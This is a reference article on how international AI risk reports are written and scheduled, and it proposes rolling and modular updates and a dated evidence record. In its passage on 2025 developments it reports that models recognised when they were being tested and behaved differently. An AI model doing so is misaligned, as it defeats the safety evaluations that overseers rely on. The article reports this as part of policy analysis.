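# Rolling, Modular and Continuous Assessment of AI Risk

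## How international AI risk reports are produced today and how old their evidence gets

An international assessment of AI risk is a report in which independent scientists summarise for governments the research on what AI systems can do, the harms they may cause, and measures that might prevent those harms. Two such assessments exist. The International AI Safety Report began with a summit in Britain in 2023 and has had two full editions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, issued its first report in July 2026. Both follow a roughly yearly schedule.

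AI can change a good deal in a year, which raises the question of whether such assessments should come out more often or in smaller pieces. The options include a permanent record of evidence, chapters on different schedules, short notes on possible future risks, and briefings prompted by particular events. Their value depends on how quickly current reports go out of date and whether that does any harm.

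### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit asked for a shared scientific account of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. An interim report came out in May 2024, around the time of a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025 and was the work of 96 experts, according to the encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report*. The second appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

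More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), under the chair, two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl) and the chapter leads. An Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback only, and the chair has final responsibility for the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of the panel, according to a notice of the same name on the chair's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat.

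Between the two editions, the team issued two shorter reports called Key Updates, the first on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The first covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. In its foreword, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) explained that the field moves too fast for one yearly publication, and that significant changes can happen within months or sometimes weeks. The second covered technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

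There appears to be no public announcement of a third Key Update or of a date for the next full edition. The Australian government, which has a seat on the advisory panel, still listed two Key Updates when it revised its page on them in June 2026 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025).

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the UN panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325. The resolution limits the panel's work to non-military AI and provides for 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may come from any one country or institution. The panel must present one summary report a year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual UN meeting. Its two co-chairs may also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and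 hear delegates' views.

The resolution also allows thematic briefs, which are short reports on a single issue. Under the resolution, the panel's output "amounts to" one annual report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", which, read strictly, could make the briefs part of the annual report. In their first report, panel members interpreted this as permission to publish briefs in addition to the annual report, and wrote that they planned to do so as pressing issues arose. Much of the UN system's flexibility depends on that interpretation.

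More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and at their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, and two senior advisers to its 2026 edition, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel.

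The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Its next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's web page for the *Preliminary Report*. The General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues after that, during a review of UN digital policy at the session that begins in 2027. The resolution also asks the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", supplemented by voluntary contributions, which have so far come from Germany, Japan, Spain and one private fund. The panel's lack of a permanent budget is a problem for any proposal that it keep a lasting record of evidence.

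### One production cycle

Planning for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report ran from February to July 2025, with two special advisers to the chair appointed for that phase. After consultation, the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. The writers named the UN panel as one of the bodies that would cover such broader concerns.

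Outside specialists then read early drafts. A consolidated draft went to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products are a large part of the report's subject. The writers considered the comments and incorporated them where they thought appropriate. The finished text uses evidence published before December 2025. This evidence cutoff, the date after which new findings are no longer considered for a publication, came about two months before the report's release on 3 February 2026.

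Planning for the second edition began within weeks of the first edition's release and the last steps ended a year later, so the team could not have produced full editions twice as often without overlapping two cycles or dropping some steps. Even on this schedule, Clare and Prunkl led the writing of both Key Updates while finishing the 2026 edition that same autumn.

The UN panel had to work faster. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes three months of work from the first meeting, with one three-day plenary in person and over 60 virtual meetings. It states no evidence cutoff, but its chart of benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI ability) runs to spring 2026, which suggests a lag of about two months there too. Some of its evidence is older, because lags add up when one synthesis draws on another. The panel relies in several places on the International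 AI Safety Report of February 2026, and evidence taken from that report was at least seven months old when the UN published the panel's work.

### Periodic, rolling, modular and continuous

Both bodies mainly produce periodic reports, which the authors write, review and publish in full at fixed intervals. Assessments can instead be rolling, modular or continuous. In a rolling assessment, the authors keep revising the published text instead of replacing it with a new edition. In a modular assessment, they divide the text into parts that they can update and publish separately. In a continuous assessment, they collect and judge evidence all the time, whether or not they publish anything.

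People tend to use "rolling", "modular" and "continuous" interchangeably, which hides three separate choices: what unit changes, what starts an update, and who approves it. The table gives the typical answers.

| Type | Unit that changes | What starts an update | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | The whole report | The calendar | The full body, once per edition |
| Rolling | Passages in a standing text | New evidence, or a short fixed schedule | Editors for small changes, perhaps the full body for large ones |
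| Modular | A chapter, or a brief on one topic | Each part's own schedule, or its authors' judgement | The part's authors and reviewers, with or without the full body |
| Continuous | The store of judged evidence | The arrival of evidence | The analysts on duty; publication is a separate decision |

These types can be combined. A body could collect evidence continuously and still publish once a year, or publish separate chapters on fixed dates. The Key Updates are a modular supplement to a periodic report. They did not change the January 2025 edition, so someone who downloaded that edition in December 2025 got the January text, with no indication of which passages the newer reports had superseded.

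It is less clear whether the UN panel plans a rolling assessment. Its members wrote that the preliminary report "will be updated progressively throughout the year", but the only next steps they list are thematic briefs and input from the Global Dialogue, which would again leave the original text unchanged.

### The age of the evidence

The simple calculations here illustrate how much each kind of speed-up would help. They were made for this reference, and neither body publishes such figures.

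Call the lag from evidence cutoff to publication L, and the interval between editions T, both in months. On publication day the newest evidence in the text is L months old. After a further s months it is L + s months old, and just before the next edition replaces it, L + T. If people consult the report at a steady rate through the year, the average age they meet is the midpoint of that range:

average age = L + T/2

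The 2026 edition had a lag of about two months, and the two full editions came out about twelve months apart. The table compares this schedule with two reforms, one that halves the interval between editions and one that halves the lag.

| | Youngest | Oldest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 2, T = 12 (now) | 2 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| L = 2, T = 6 (half the interval) | 2 months | 8 months | 5 months |
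| L = 1, T = 12 (half the lag) | 1 month | 13 months | 7 months |

Publishing twice a year would lower the average age of the evidence more than removing the two-month lag, which would bring it down only to six months. Each month cut from the lag lowers the average by a full month, compared with half a month for each month cut from the interval, but there are only two months of lag to cut. In general, halving the interval lowers the average more than halving the lag whenever the interval is more than twice as long as the lag. For a yearly report, the lag would have to exceed six months before halving it helped more. A shorter lag also mostly means a shorter review, and these reports get their standing from review. On these figures, it is better to leave review alone and publish more often, if resources allow.

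The same method gives a rough estimate of how much the Key Updates helped. The October 2025 update, on capabilities, came about eight and a half months after one full edition and three and a half months before the next. Assuming a two-month lag throughout, the capabilities evidence available to someone who read both the update and the main report was about five and a half months old on average, compared with eight months for someone who read only the main report. An update at the exact midpoint would have lowered the average to five months. The November update, on safeguards, helped less because it came later in the cycle, and the average age of the evidence on that topic was a little over six months.

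No one has announced any updates to the 2026 edition, so its newest evidence was a year old on 5 December 2026.

The formula counts from the cutoff date, so it gives the age of only the newest evidence. Most of the sources a report cites are older than that, and even a study published in November 2025 may rely on tests from the spring. The true average age of the evidence is therefore higher than the formula suggests, and in some fields much higher.

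### The argument for change

Old evidence is a problem only if something follows from it. The case for replacing or supplementing the yearly report rests on four premises:

1. Important evidence changes within a single cycle.
2. Outdated assessments lead to worse decisions.
3. Authors can update parts of an assessment without making the whole inconsistent.
4. A text that changes faster keeps the authority of the one its participants agreed on.

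Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to want a more current text. Premises 3 and 4 are claims that the drawbacks are acceptable, which depends on the details of each design that later sections cover. The first two premises can be tested here.

#### Does important evidence change within a cycle?

For test scores, the answer is plainly yes. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), written to mark the first Key Update, compares scores from around the start of 2025 with scores from October. The UN panel's figures extend the comparison to 2026. The comparison covers three tests made up of questions that experts wrote to be difficult: Humanity's Last Exam, which spans over 100 subjects, FrontierMath, which tests mathematics, and GPQA Diamond, which tests science at doctoral level.

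| Best score | Around the start of 2025 | October 2025 | UN report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% | about 25% | 45% |
| FrontierMath | about 10% | about 25% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond | about 75% | about 85% | about 95% |

The table gives conflicting starting scores for two tests. The UN panel puts the best FrontierMath score in January 2025 at 19%, while Bengio and colleagues put it at about 10%. For Humanity's Last Exam, the panel starts from 8% and Bengio and colleagues from about 5%. Neither text explains the difference, but the two groups may have counted different models or different versions of the tests. The discrepancy is small, but it leaves readers with two answers to how fast scores rose in 2025, even though the same man chairs one project and co-chairs the other.

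A rising score is not important evidence by itself, though. The first Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, gives several reasons to distrust such scores. Models may have seen the questions in training. In one analysis of a well-known coding test, up to 35% of the wording of the models' output matched the test material. In another study, performance fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. Leading systems also still succeeded less than 40% of the time on simulated workplace tasks such as customer service. A policymaker who did not know that scores on an exam had risen from 5% to 25% may therefore have lacked little important evidence.

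In 2025 the judgements of people close to the technology changed in ways a policymaker would have wanted to know about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra protections because their own tests could not rule out that it would help someone make a biological weapon. The number of companies with a published framework for managing severe risks more than doubled, to at least 12. Researchers documented models that recognised when they were being tested and behaved differently as a result, which weakens the main method for deciding whether a model is safe to release. These changes all happened between the first and second editions, and they support Premise 1 even without the benchmarks.

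The case for frequent updates fails for other subjects, such as labour markets. Bengio and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the overall effects of AI on jobs and wages remained limited. In February 2026 they reported no effect on overall employment, with some signs of falling demand for young workers in exposed occupations such as writing. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported both a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among exposed American workers aged 22 to 25 and Danish data that showed almost no effect, and declined to draw a conclusion. Because these three documents, published within nine months, had much the same message, a quarterly chapter on labour markets would mostly repeat itself.

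Anyone with access to a new model can test it the day it comes out, but effects on wages, productivity or people's ability to think for themselves appear only after firms and households have changed their habits. Researchers then need time to gather the data. Some evidence therefore changes faster partly because it is easier to measure, and a body that publishes whenever something changes will drift towards that evidence.

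Another objection is that early findings often turn out to be wrong or overstated, so a slow report filters out mistakes that a fast one would print. Neither body gives figures on how often this happens, but the doubts about coding scores are the sort of correction that takes months to arrive. If a finding can come out at any point in the cycle, it waits T/2 on average before the cutoff, and other researchers can check it during that time. The wait averages six months with yearly editions and three with half-yearly ones. A shorter interval therefore reduces the average age of the text and the average time for checking by the same amount.

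This is a serious drawback, but it matters more for some findings than for others. There is time to replicate a claim that AI raises productivity by some percentage. But when a developer announces that it can no longer rule out a dangerous use of its product, the announcement itself is important evidence, and waiting another six months would not make it more accurate. Premise 1 therefore holds for capabilities, safeguards and misuse, but mostly fails for economic and social effects.

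#### Do outdated assessments lead to worse decisions?

The usual support for premise 2 is what both bodies call the evidence dilemma. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The UN panel puts more weight on the second danger, that the evidence may arrive too late to act on.

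The dilemma is real, but it is a weaker argument for faster reports than it seems, because it concerns the delay between something happening and researchers having good evidence of it. Faster reports cannot summarise unfinished studies. More frequent publication shortens only the later delay between a finding and its reader, L + T/2. Evidence about a new model's coding ability takes days to gather, so this later delay is nearly all of the total. Evidence about AI's effect on employment takes years, so moving from yearly to half-yearly editions, which saves three months, hardly matters.

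An old report harms a decision only if the decision-maker relies on the report, the decision is made after the evidence has changed but before the next edition, and the newer evidence would have changed the decision.

Some governments and companies depend on these reports much more than others. Britain has its own institute for testing advanced models, which also helps run the report's secretariat, so British ministers can learn what a new system can do without a yearly report. The companies that added protections in 2025 acted on their own tests. But the UN panel writes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. An outdated report could hurt governments in that position most, because they have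 few other sources to check it against.

The present system's timing is better than its critics allow, because both bodies time their reports for meetings. Delegates in Geneva in July 2026 had a report that was five days old, and those at the India summit had one published the month of the summit. The evidence is eight months old on average if people read the report evenly through the year, but the relevant age is closer to the two-month minimum if important decisions cluster around the meetings. But parliaments, regulators and companies do not schedule their decisions around summits, and the meetings themselves are for discussion, with the Global Dialogue having no power to regulate or enforce anything.

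An old report can mislead. Suppose an official in September 2025 was drafting a rule that made a model's release depend on prior safety tests, and relied on that January's edition. By September there was growing evidence that some models can distinguish tests from real use, which is a reason to add checks after release. The official would not have learned of this until the Key Update in October, or otherwise until February. But Bengio and colleagues cautioned that the evidence came mainly from laboratories and that its implications for real use were uncertain, so a careful official might have written the same rule anyway.

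That case is hypothetical. Neither body has shown that a government made a worse decision because its assessment was out of date, or a better one because of a Key Update. Premise 2 is plausible for fast-moving subjects and for governments without their own experts, but is otherwise an assumption.

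## A permanent, dated record of evidence and claims

To revise an assessment every few months, its authors must know which evidence each statement depends on and when someone last checked it. A yearly report can do without this information because its authors review everything for each edition. An evidence record is a permanent, dated store of claims, their sources and the authors' confidence in them. It could let authors recheck only the statements that new findings affect. The idea comes from medicine, where some research teams update their reviews of treatments as new trials appear.

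Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel appears to have published such a record. The design below is this reference's own illustration and borrows features from existing databases.

### What an entry contains

Each entry covers one claim. The example in the table comes from the *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which reported that the best models could answer about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The confidence level, review date and editor are hypothetical.

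| Field | Entry in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The best AI models answer about 26% of the exam's questions correctly |
| Scope | Models available by August 2025, as tested by Scale AI |
| Supporting sources | Scale AI's public table of results |
| Opposing sources | None on the score itself |
| Source type | Test results from a company that helped create the exam |
| Confidence | High |
| Last checked | October 2025 |
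| Next review | January 2026 |
| Responsible editor | A named member of the writing team |
| Version history | Version 1, with no earlier wording |

The scope field would have prevented some of the confusion over this exam's score at the start of 2025. Bengio and colleagues put it at about 5% in their article, while the UN panel put it at 8%. The Key Update gives under 5%, but for models released in early 2024. If the Key Update's date is right, the article dated the lower score a year too late, and the UN figure is consistent with the Key Update. An editor who had to fill in a date and a set of models for each score would probably have noticed the discrepancy.

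Each claim needs its own level of confidence, because one source can support some claims well and others badly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). This is the task length, measured in hours of work for a human expert, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The claim that the horizon doubles every few months therefore deserves more confidence than the claim that a particular model has a horizon of ten hours,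 although both come from the same chart.

The source type field helps an editor decide how much checking a finding needs, but it is a poor substitute for the checking. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonym, and AI wrote practically all the code for the analysis, so a ranking by prestige would put the post near the bottom. But the code is public, so an editor with the right skills could check the result more thoroughly than many results in journals.

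The record needs to show when it was last checked as well as when it last changed. METR warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models, and it lists three that it had not measured, including GPT-5.5. A reader who finds no new figure on such a page cannot tell whether anyone has checked for changes.

### How a finding enters and how a claim expires

When a new result appears, an analyst logs it with its date and source and looks for the claims it affects. The analyst then grades the result by asking who did the work, whether they had a conflict of interest, whether others can check the data, and how directly the result addresses each claim. METR checks its own measurements in a similar way. It runs each task six times, searches the runs for signs that the model cheated, and has several people review the suspicious ones before it publishes. This process takes at least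 one to two weeks per model.

The responsible editor then decides how the finding affects the claim. If the finding agrees with the current wording, the editor adds the source and updates the date of the last check. If it is better or newer evidence of the same kind, the editor rewrites the claim and moves the old wording to the version history. If it conflicts with the claim but does not settle the matter, the editor lists it under opposing sources and may lower the confidence level. For example, Anthropic reported that one version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 65% on the science test GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to different test settings, so the entry should keep both numbers.

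An editor can also set a finding aside because it is too weak or does not address the claim. The finding and the reason should stay in the record, because other researchers may later confirm the finding and its authors can see why it had no effect. After revising a claim, the editor flags the other claims that rely on it so that someone can check whether they still hold.

Present-tense claims also need to expire. "In August 2025 the best score was about 26%" will always be true if it was true then, but "the best score is about 26%" was out of date within months. The record should therefore keep the dated finding permanently and give the present-tense claim a review date. If nobody has checked the claim by then, it stays visible with a warning, and authors should not use it in new text.

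How soon a claim should expire depends on how fast it changes and how large an error its users can accept:

review interval = acceptable error / expected change per month

The best exam score in the two international reports rose from 26% in August 2025 to 45% by about May 2026, or roughly two percentage points a month. If an error of five points is acceptable, someone should check the score about every two and a half months. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the acceptable error is a ratio:

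review interval = doubling time × log₂(acceptable ratio)

The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At that rate, a user who can accept a figure too low by a factor of up to 1.5 needs to check it every 2.3 to 4.1 months. A claim about AI's overall effect on employment, which changed little across three reports in nine months, could go a year between checks.

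These intervals are set as if change were steady, but it often is not. An important new result should prompt a review at once. Review dates are for claims that nobody has had a reason to reopen sooner.

Sometimes the number is still correct but no longer useful. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because the test had become too easy for the best models. Scores near the maximum cannot rise much further, so flat scores no longer mean that progress has stopped. The editor should then retire the claim, keep its history and look for a harder test.

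### One score from 2025 to 2026

The exam score shows how this would work. After the 26% in the Key Update, the next important figures came in April 2026, when Anthropic reported results for its Claude Mythos Preview model. It scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution, according to a web summary of the results that shares the exam's name, *Humanity's Last Exam*. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave the best score as 45%. In November Anthropic announced newer models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and described them as better at reasoning. The editor should look for new scores as soon as an announcement like that appears.

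| Published | Score | Tester | What the editor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26% | Scale AI | Opens the entry |
| April 2026 | 56.8% without tools, 64.7% with tools | Anthropic | Opens two entries for developers' own tests |
| July 2026 | 45% | Scale AI | Replaces 26% in the first entry |

In July 2026, the UN panel published a "top" score almost 12 points below one that a developer had reported three months earlier. The panel knew of the developer's model, Claude Mythos Preview, since it cites Anthropic's April report on it. But it took its exam scores from Scale AI's results, which probably did not include that model. Neither number is wrong, but "top scores" is misleading unless readers are told which results it covers.

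The UN panel's July figure is almost 20 points lower than Anthropic's April figure with tools. Tools alone account for 7.9 points of that gap, and the rest may come from differences in the models tested or in the test settings. Without these details, someone comparing the two figures would conclude that scores had fallen in three months.

Even a single tester's score can combine what a model knows with how often it refuses to answer. In Artificial Analysis's test, Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, refused to answer 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it attempted. The 58% figure is better for claims about what the model knows, while 53% is better for claims about what an ordinary user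 can get from it.

None of these revisions changes the inference from the score to risk, which needs its own entry and evidence. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues cautioned that a strong test score does not guarantee reliable performance in practice, and more recent studies support them. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a related group correctly. The editor would add both studies to the entry on practical ability and leave its wording unchanged.

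A model that fails nearly all expert questions in chemistry and biology is unlikely to be much help to someone making a weapon, so the low scores of 2024 were somewhat reassuring. A score of nearly 65% removes that reassurance, though it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Any assessment that gave low scores as a reason for calm should be revised to remove that reason. Judging whether the danger has grown requires more direct evidence, such as developers' tests of how much a model helps with the steps of making a weapon. The UN panel wrote in July that the extent of this risk remained poorly understood.

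### Databases that come close

Several public databases already have some of these features. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collects risks described in other publications. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) calls it a living database and sorts the risks into seven domains and 23 subdomains. Version 4, announced in MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), added nine publications and about 200 risk categories. METR and Epoch store test results instead.

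| Resource | What it stores | How often it changes | Who judges the entries | Old versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Over 1,700 risks, sorted by cause and subject | Updates in December 2024, April 2025 and December 2025 | MIT's research team | Numbered versions, with notes on additions |
| METR's time-horizon page | The length of task that leading models can complete | 17 log entries between March 2025 and May 2026 | METR's staff | Results from the original set of tasks beside those from the larger current set |
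| Epoch AI's benchmark data | Scores on dozens of tests, with a source for each | Often, on no stated schedule | Epoch for its own tests, mostly the tests' creators for others | Old and new versions of some tests |

METR's page is the closest to an evidence record. It has a dated log, public code and data, and a standing warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In March 2026 METR logged a correction to a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. The one-line entry does not give the old and new figures, so anyone who had quoted a February figure would have to check the data to see whether it had changed. A full version history would show both figures together.

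Epoch keeps more detail about each result. When it rebuilt the database, Epoch AI explained that it stores every prompt, answer and score for many of its own tests so that others can look for errors. It also lists old and new versions of the mathematics test FrontierMath separately, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. But its documentation doesn't commit to keeping earlier copies of the whole dataset, which someone would need to reconstruct the evidence as it stood on a given day.

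Frequent updates are feasible when the entries are simple. Epoch adds entries to its separate database of AI models almost every day and updates a downloadable file of the data daily (Epoch AI's *Database updates*). Staff add easily found facts at once and often leave harder estimates, such as the computing power used for training, for later. The maintainers of an evidence record could similarly add each finding on the day it appears and mark it "not yet graded".

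The record also needs to track changes to the grading rules. In June 2024, Epoch AI redefined the confidence field in that database so that each level corresponds to a 90% range for the estimated value, according to its *Changelog*. After such a change, the same grade can mean different things in old and new entries unless someone regrades the old ones.

Two other projects monitor risk more directly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents compiled from news reports, which the UN panel cites as one way to track what systems do after release. News reports can establish that something happened, but a rise in their number may reflect more harm or more interest from journalists. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, tests leading models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and is meant to report every quarter.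 Both projects could supply evidence for an international record, but someone would still have to interpret that evidence.

### Collecting evidence and weighing it

One objection to this idea is that a database collects findings but does not weigh them. The 1,700 entries in the MIT repository, for example, show which risks people have written about, but a risk that appears in 50 publications is not necessarily more likely than one that appears in two. A government that received such a list instead of the yearly report would have less guidance, even though it would have more information.

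A record can store judgements as well as findings. METR already does this when it marks its longest measurements as unreliable. The entry on practical ability would also do this, by contrasting the rising exam scores with the studies by Hong and by Kelly and colleagues and giving the editor's conclusion. Judgements in a record have an advantage over those in a report, because others can see the reasons, the date and the name of the person responsible.

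The disagreement over METR's chart is a good test of this reply. Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that took people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Fithian does not reject the measure, but recommends reading it together with charts that show how well it fits the data. An editor could record moderate confidence in the horizon as a measure of difficulty, and give the reason.

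The reply works less well for an assessment as a whole. A minister may want to know whether AI has become more dangerous this year, or whether cyberattacks deserve more attention than job losses. No single entry covers questions like these, and the average confidence level of several hundred entries would be meaningless. Someone still has to consider the claims together, decide which matter most and write the synthesis. A record can make that work faster and easier to check.

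### Upkeep and funding

The work of maintaining the record depends mainly on how many claims it holds and how often staff review them. The UN panel's preliminary report cites more than 380 sources, so suppose its record held 400 claims. If half needed four reviews a year and half needed one, staff would do 1,000 reviews a year. At three hours each, these would take 3,000 hours, or about two full-time staff. This illustration leaves out setting up the record and the time of outside specialists, and disputed claims would take much longer than three hours.

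Two salaries are a small expense for an international body, but 1,000 reviews a year is about 20 a week, too many for the panel's 40 members to decide together. Staff or individual members would have to make most of the judgements. Delegating them would be harder than finding the money, because the authority of the panel's report comes from its members.

The record also needs lasting funding. Epoch relies mainly on philanthropic grants and donations, and METR says that limited capacity stops it from measuring every model. The UN panel depends partly on voluntary contributions, and its mandate comes up for review. When funding ends, a website can stay online for years and look current. Review dates would help, because each claim would show the warning once its date had passed. Open data would let someone else continue the work, as Epoch's licence allows for its own data. METR's public data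 were enough for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but one remaining check needed information that METR had not released.

Access to models can be another obstacle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms required Anthropic to retain data from the test, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions. Even a well-funded record would therefore have lacked this result.

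### The bias towards what is easy to measure

Databases tend to fill with results from tests that are easy to run. Epoch began with two tests partly because they were convenient. METR's original tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether a model has succeeded. METR notes that most jobs are messier than these tasks and that models do worse on messier tasks.

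METR began to correct for this in November 2026 with a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tests need human judges, so they cost more and come out less often. Without deliberate effort, a record would contain dozens of recent entries on coding and very few on judgement.

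The gap is wider for effects on society. The UN panel found that evidence on the impacts of AI comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and that studies of how AI affects people's autonomy offer snapshots and don't show how the effects build up. A policymaker who saw 60 entries on software and three on child safety might conclude that software mattered more.

Entries for missing evidence would reduce this bias. The panel's preliminary report lists seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, environmental costs and whether governance measures work. Each could become an entry with a responsible editor and a review date. One entry might be "No reliable evidence shows whether AI's gains on individual tasks add up to growth across the economy; last checked July 2026". The editor would then have to look for new studies on a schedule, even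 if no test result prompted a search.

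## Chapters updated on different schedules

With a good evidence record, authors can see which statements are out of date, but they still have to decide which parts of the assessment to reissue and when. In a modular assessment, they could revise a chapter on cyberattacks twice a year and a chapter on jobs every two years, instead of rewriting both every January. The benefit depends on where they divide the text and on how much the pace of change differs between subjects.

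### Where to divide an assessment

In a good module, or separately updated part, most of the sources matter to no other chapter, the module's own experts can judge the evidence without bringing in people from elsewhere, and few of the conclusions would change if another chapter changed. These tests are this reference's own. They are easy to try on the UN panel's preliminary report, which has chapters on seven domains: AI science; applications in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance.

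The chapter on the economy is well suited to its own schedule. It draws mostly on studies of productivity and employment, which economists can judge. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a large survey of forecasters in which most of the disagreement about the economy remained even when they considered the same scenario for AI progress, because they disagreed about how labour markets would absorb the technology. So although a more capable AI should affect the economy more, the economists would not have to start again when new test scores came out.

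The chapter on security, systems and the environment fails the first two tests. It covers both software vulnerabilities and electronic waste, which have almost no sources or specialists in common. The governance chapter fails the third because one of its main conclusions, that evaluation methods lag behind AI capabilities, depends on how fast capabilities advance.

Some subjects belong in several chapters. Deepfakes appear in the security chapter as a threat to trust in genuine recordings, in the democracy chapter as a tool for misleading voters, and in the child safety chapter as a means of sexual abuse. If someone found a reliable way to detect them, three groups would have to revise their text. It would be better to keep the technical evidence in one chapter and have the others cite it. Dividing the report into smaller pieces would not solve this, and each additional module would need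 its own reviewers and release.

### Four working groups on a six-month cycle

Four months before the UN created its panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a body whose parts would publish separately. The proposal responded to a draft resolution that called for timely outputs, including one annual report. An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 scientists with no current ties to industry or government would oversee four working groups and write the annual report. A council of 40 member states would approve that report, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus.

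| Working group | Subjects | Suggested partner |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and risks | What advanced systems can do, malicious use, malfunction, loss of control | UK AI Security Institute |
| Impacts | Changes to the economy and society, including jobs, climate and privacy | UNESCO |
| Accessibility | Training, adoption, and countries' capacity to use AI | UN Development Programme |
| Sustainable development | Uses such as vaccine development, energy management and irrigation | International Telecommunication Union |

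Each group would have 15 to 20 outside experts, up to three of whom could have ties to industry. A member of the Expert Committee would chair it, and the partner organisation would supply a vice-chair. Morse and colleagues expected some experts to leave before their two-year terms ended because of the workload, and wanted each group to include an institution that would retain knowledge of how the last report was made.

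Every group would publish a report and then an update six months later. As soon as a group approved a text, the text would go out as a preliminary draft, then become final after consultation with the Expert Committee. The committee would start the annual report from the first set of group reports, add the updates, and publish in time for the Global Dialogue. For a Dialogue in July, the groups might publish in November and May. The committee could then begin drafting in November and would have two months to add the May updates. The groups could also issue ad hoc reports in less than six months, on topics their chairs chose.

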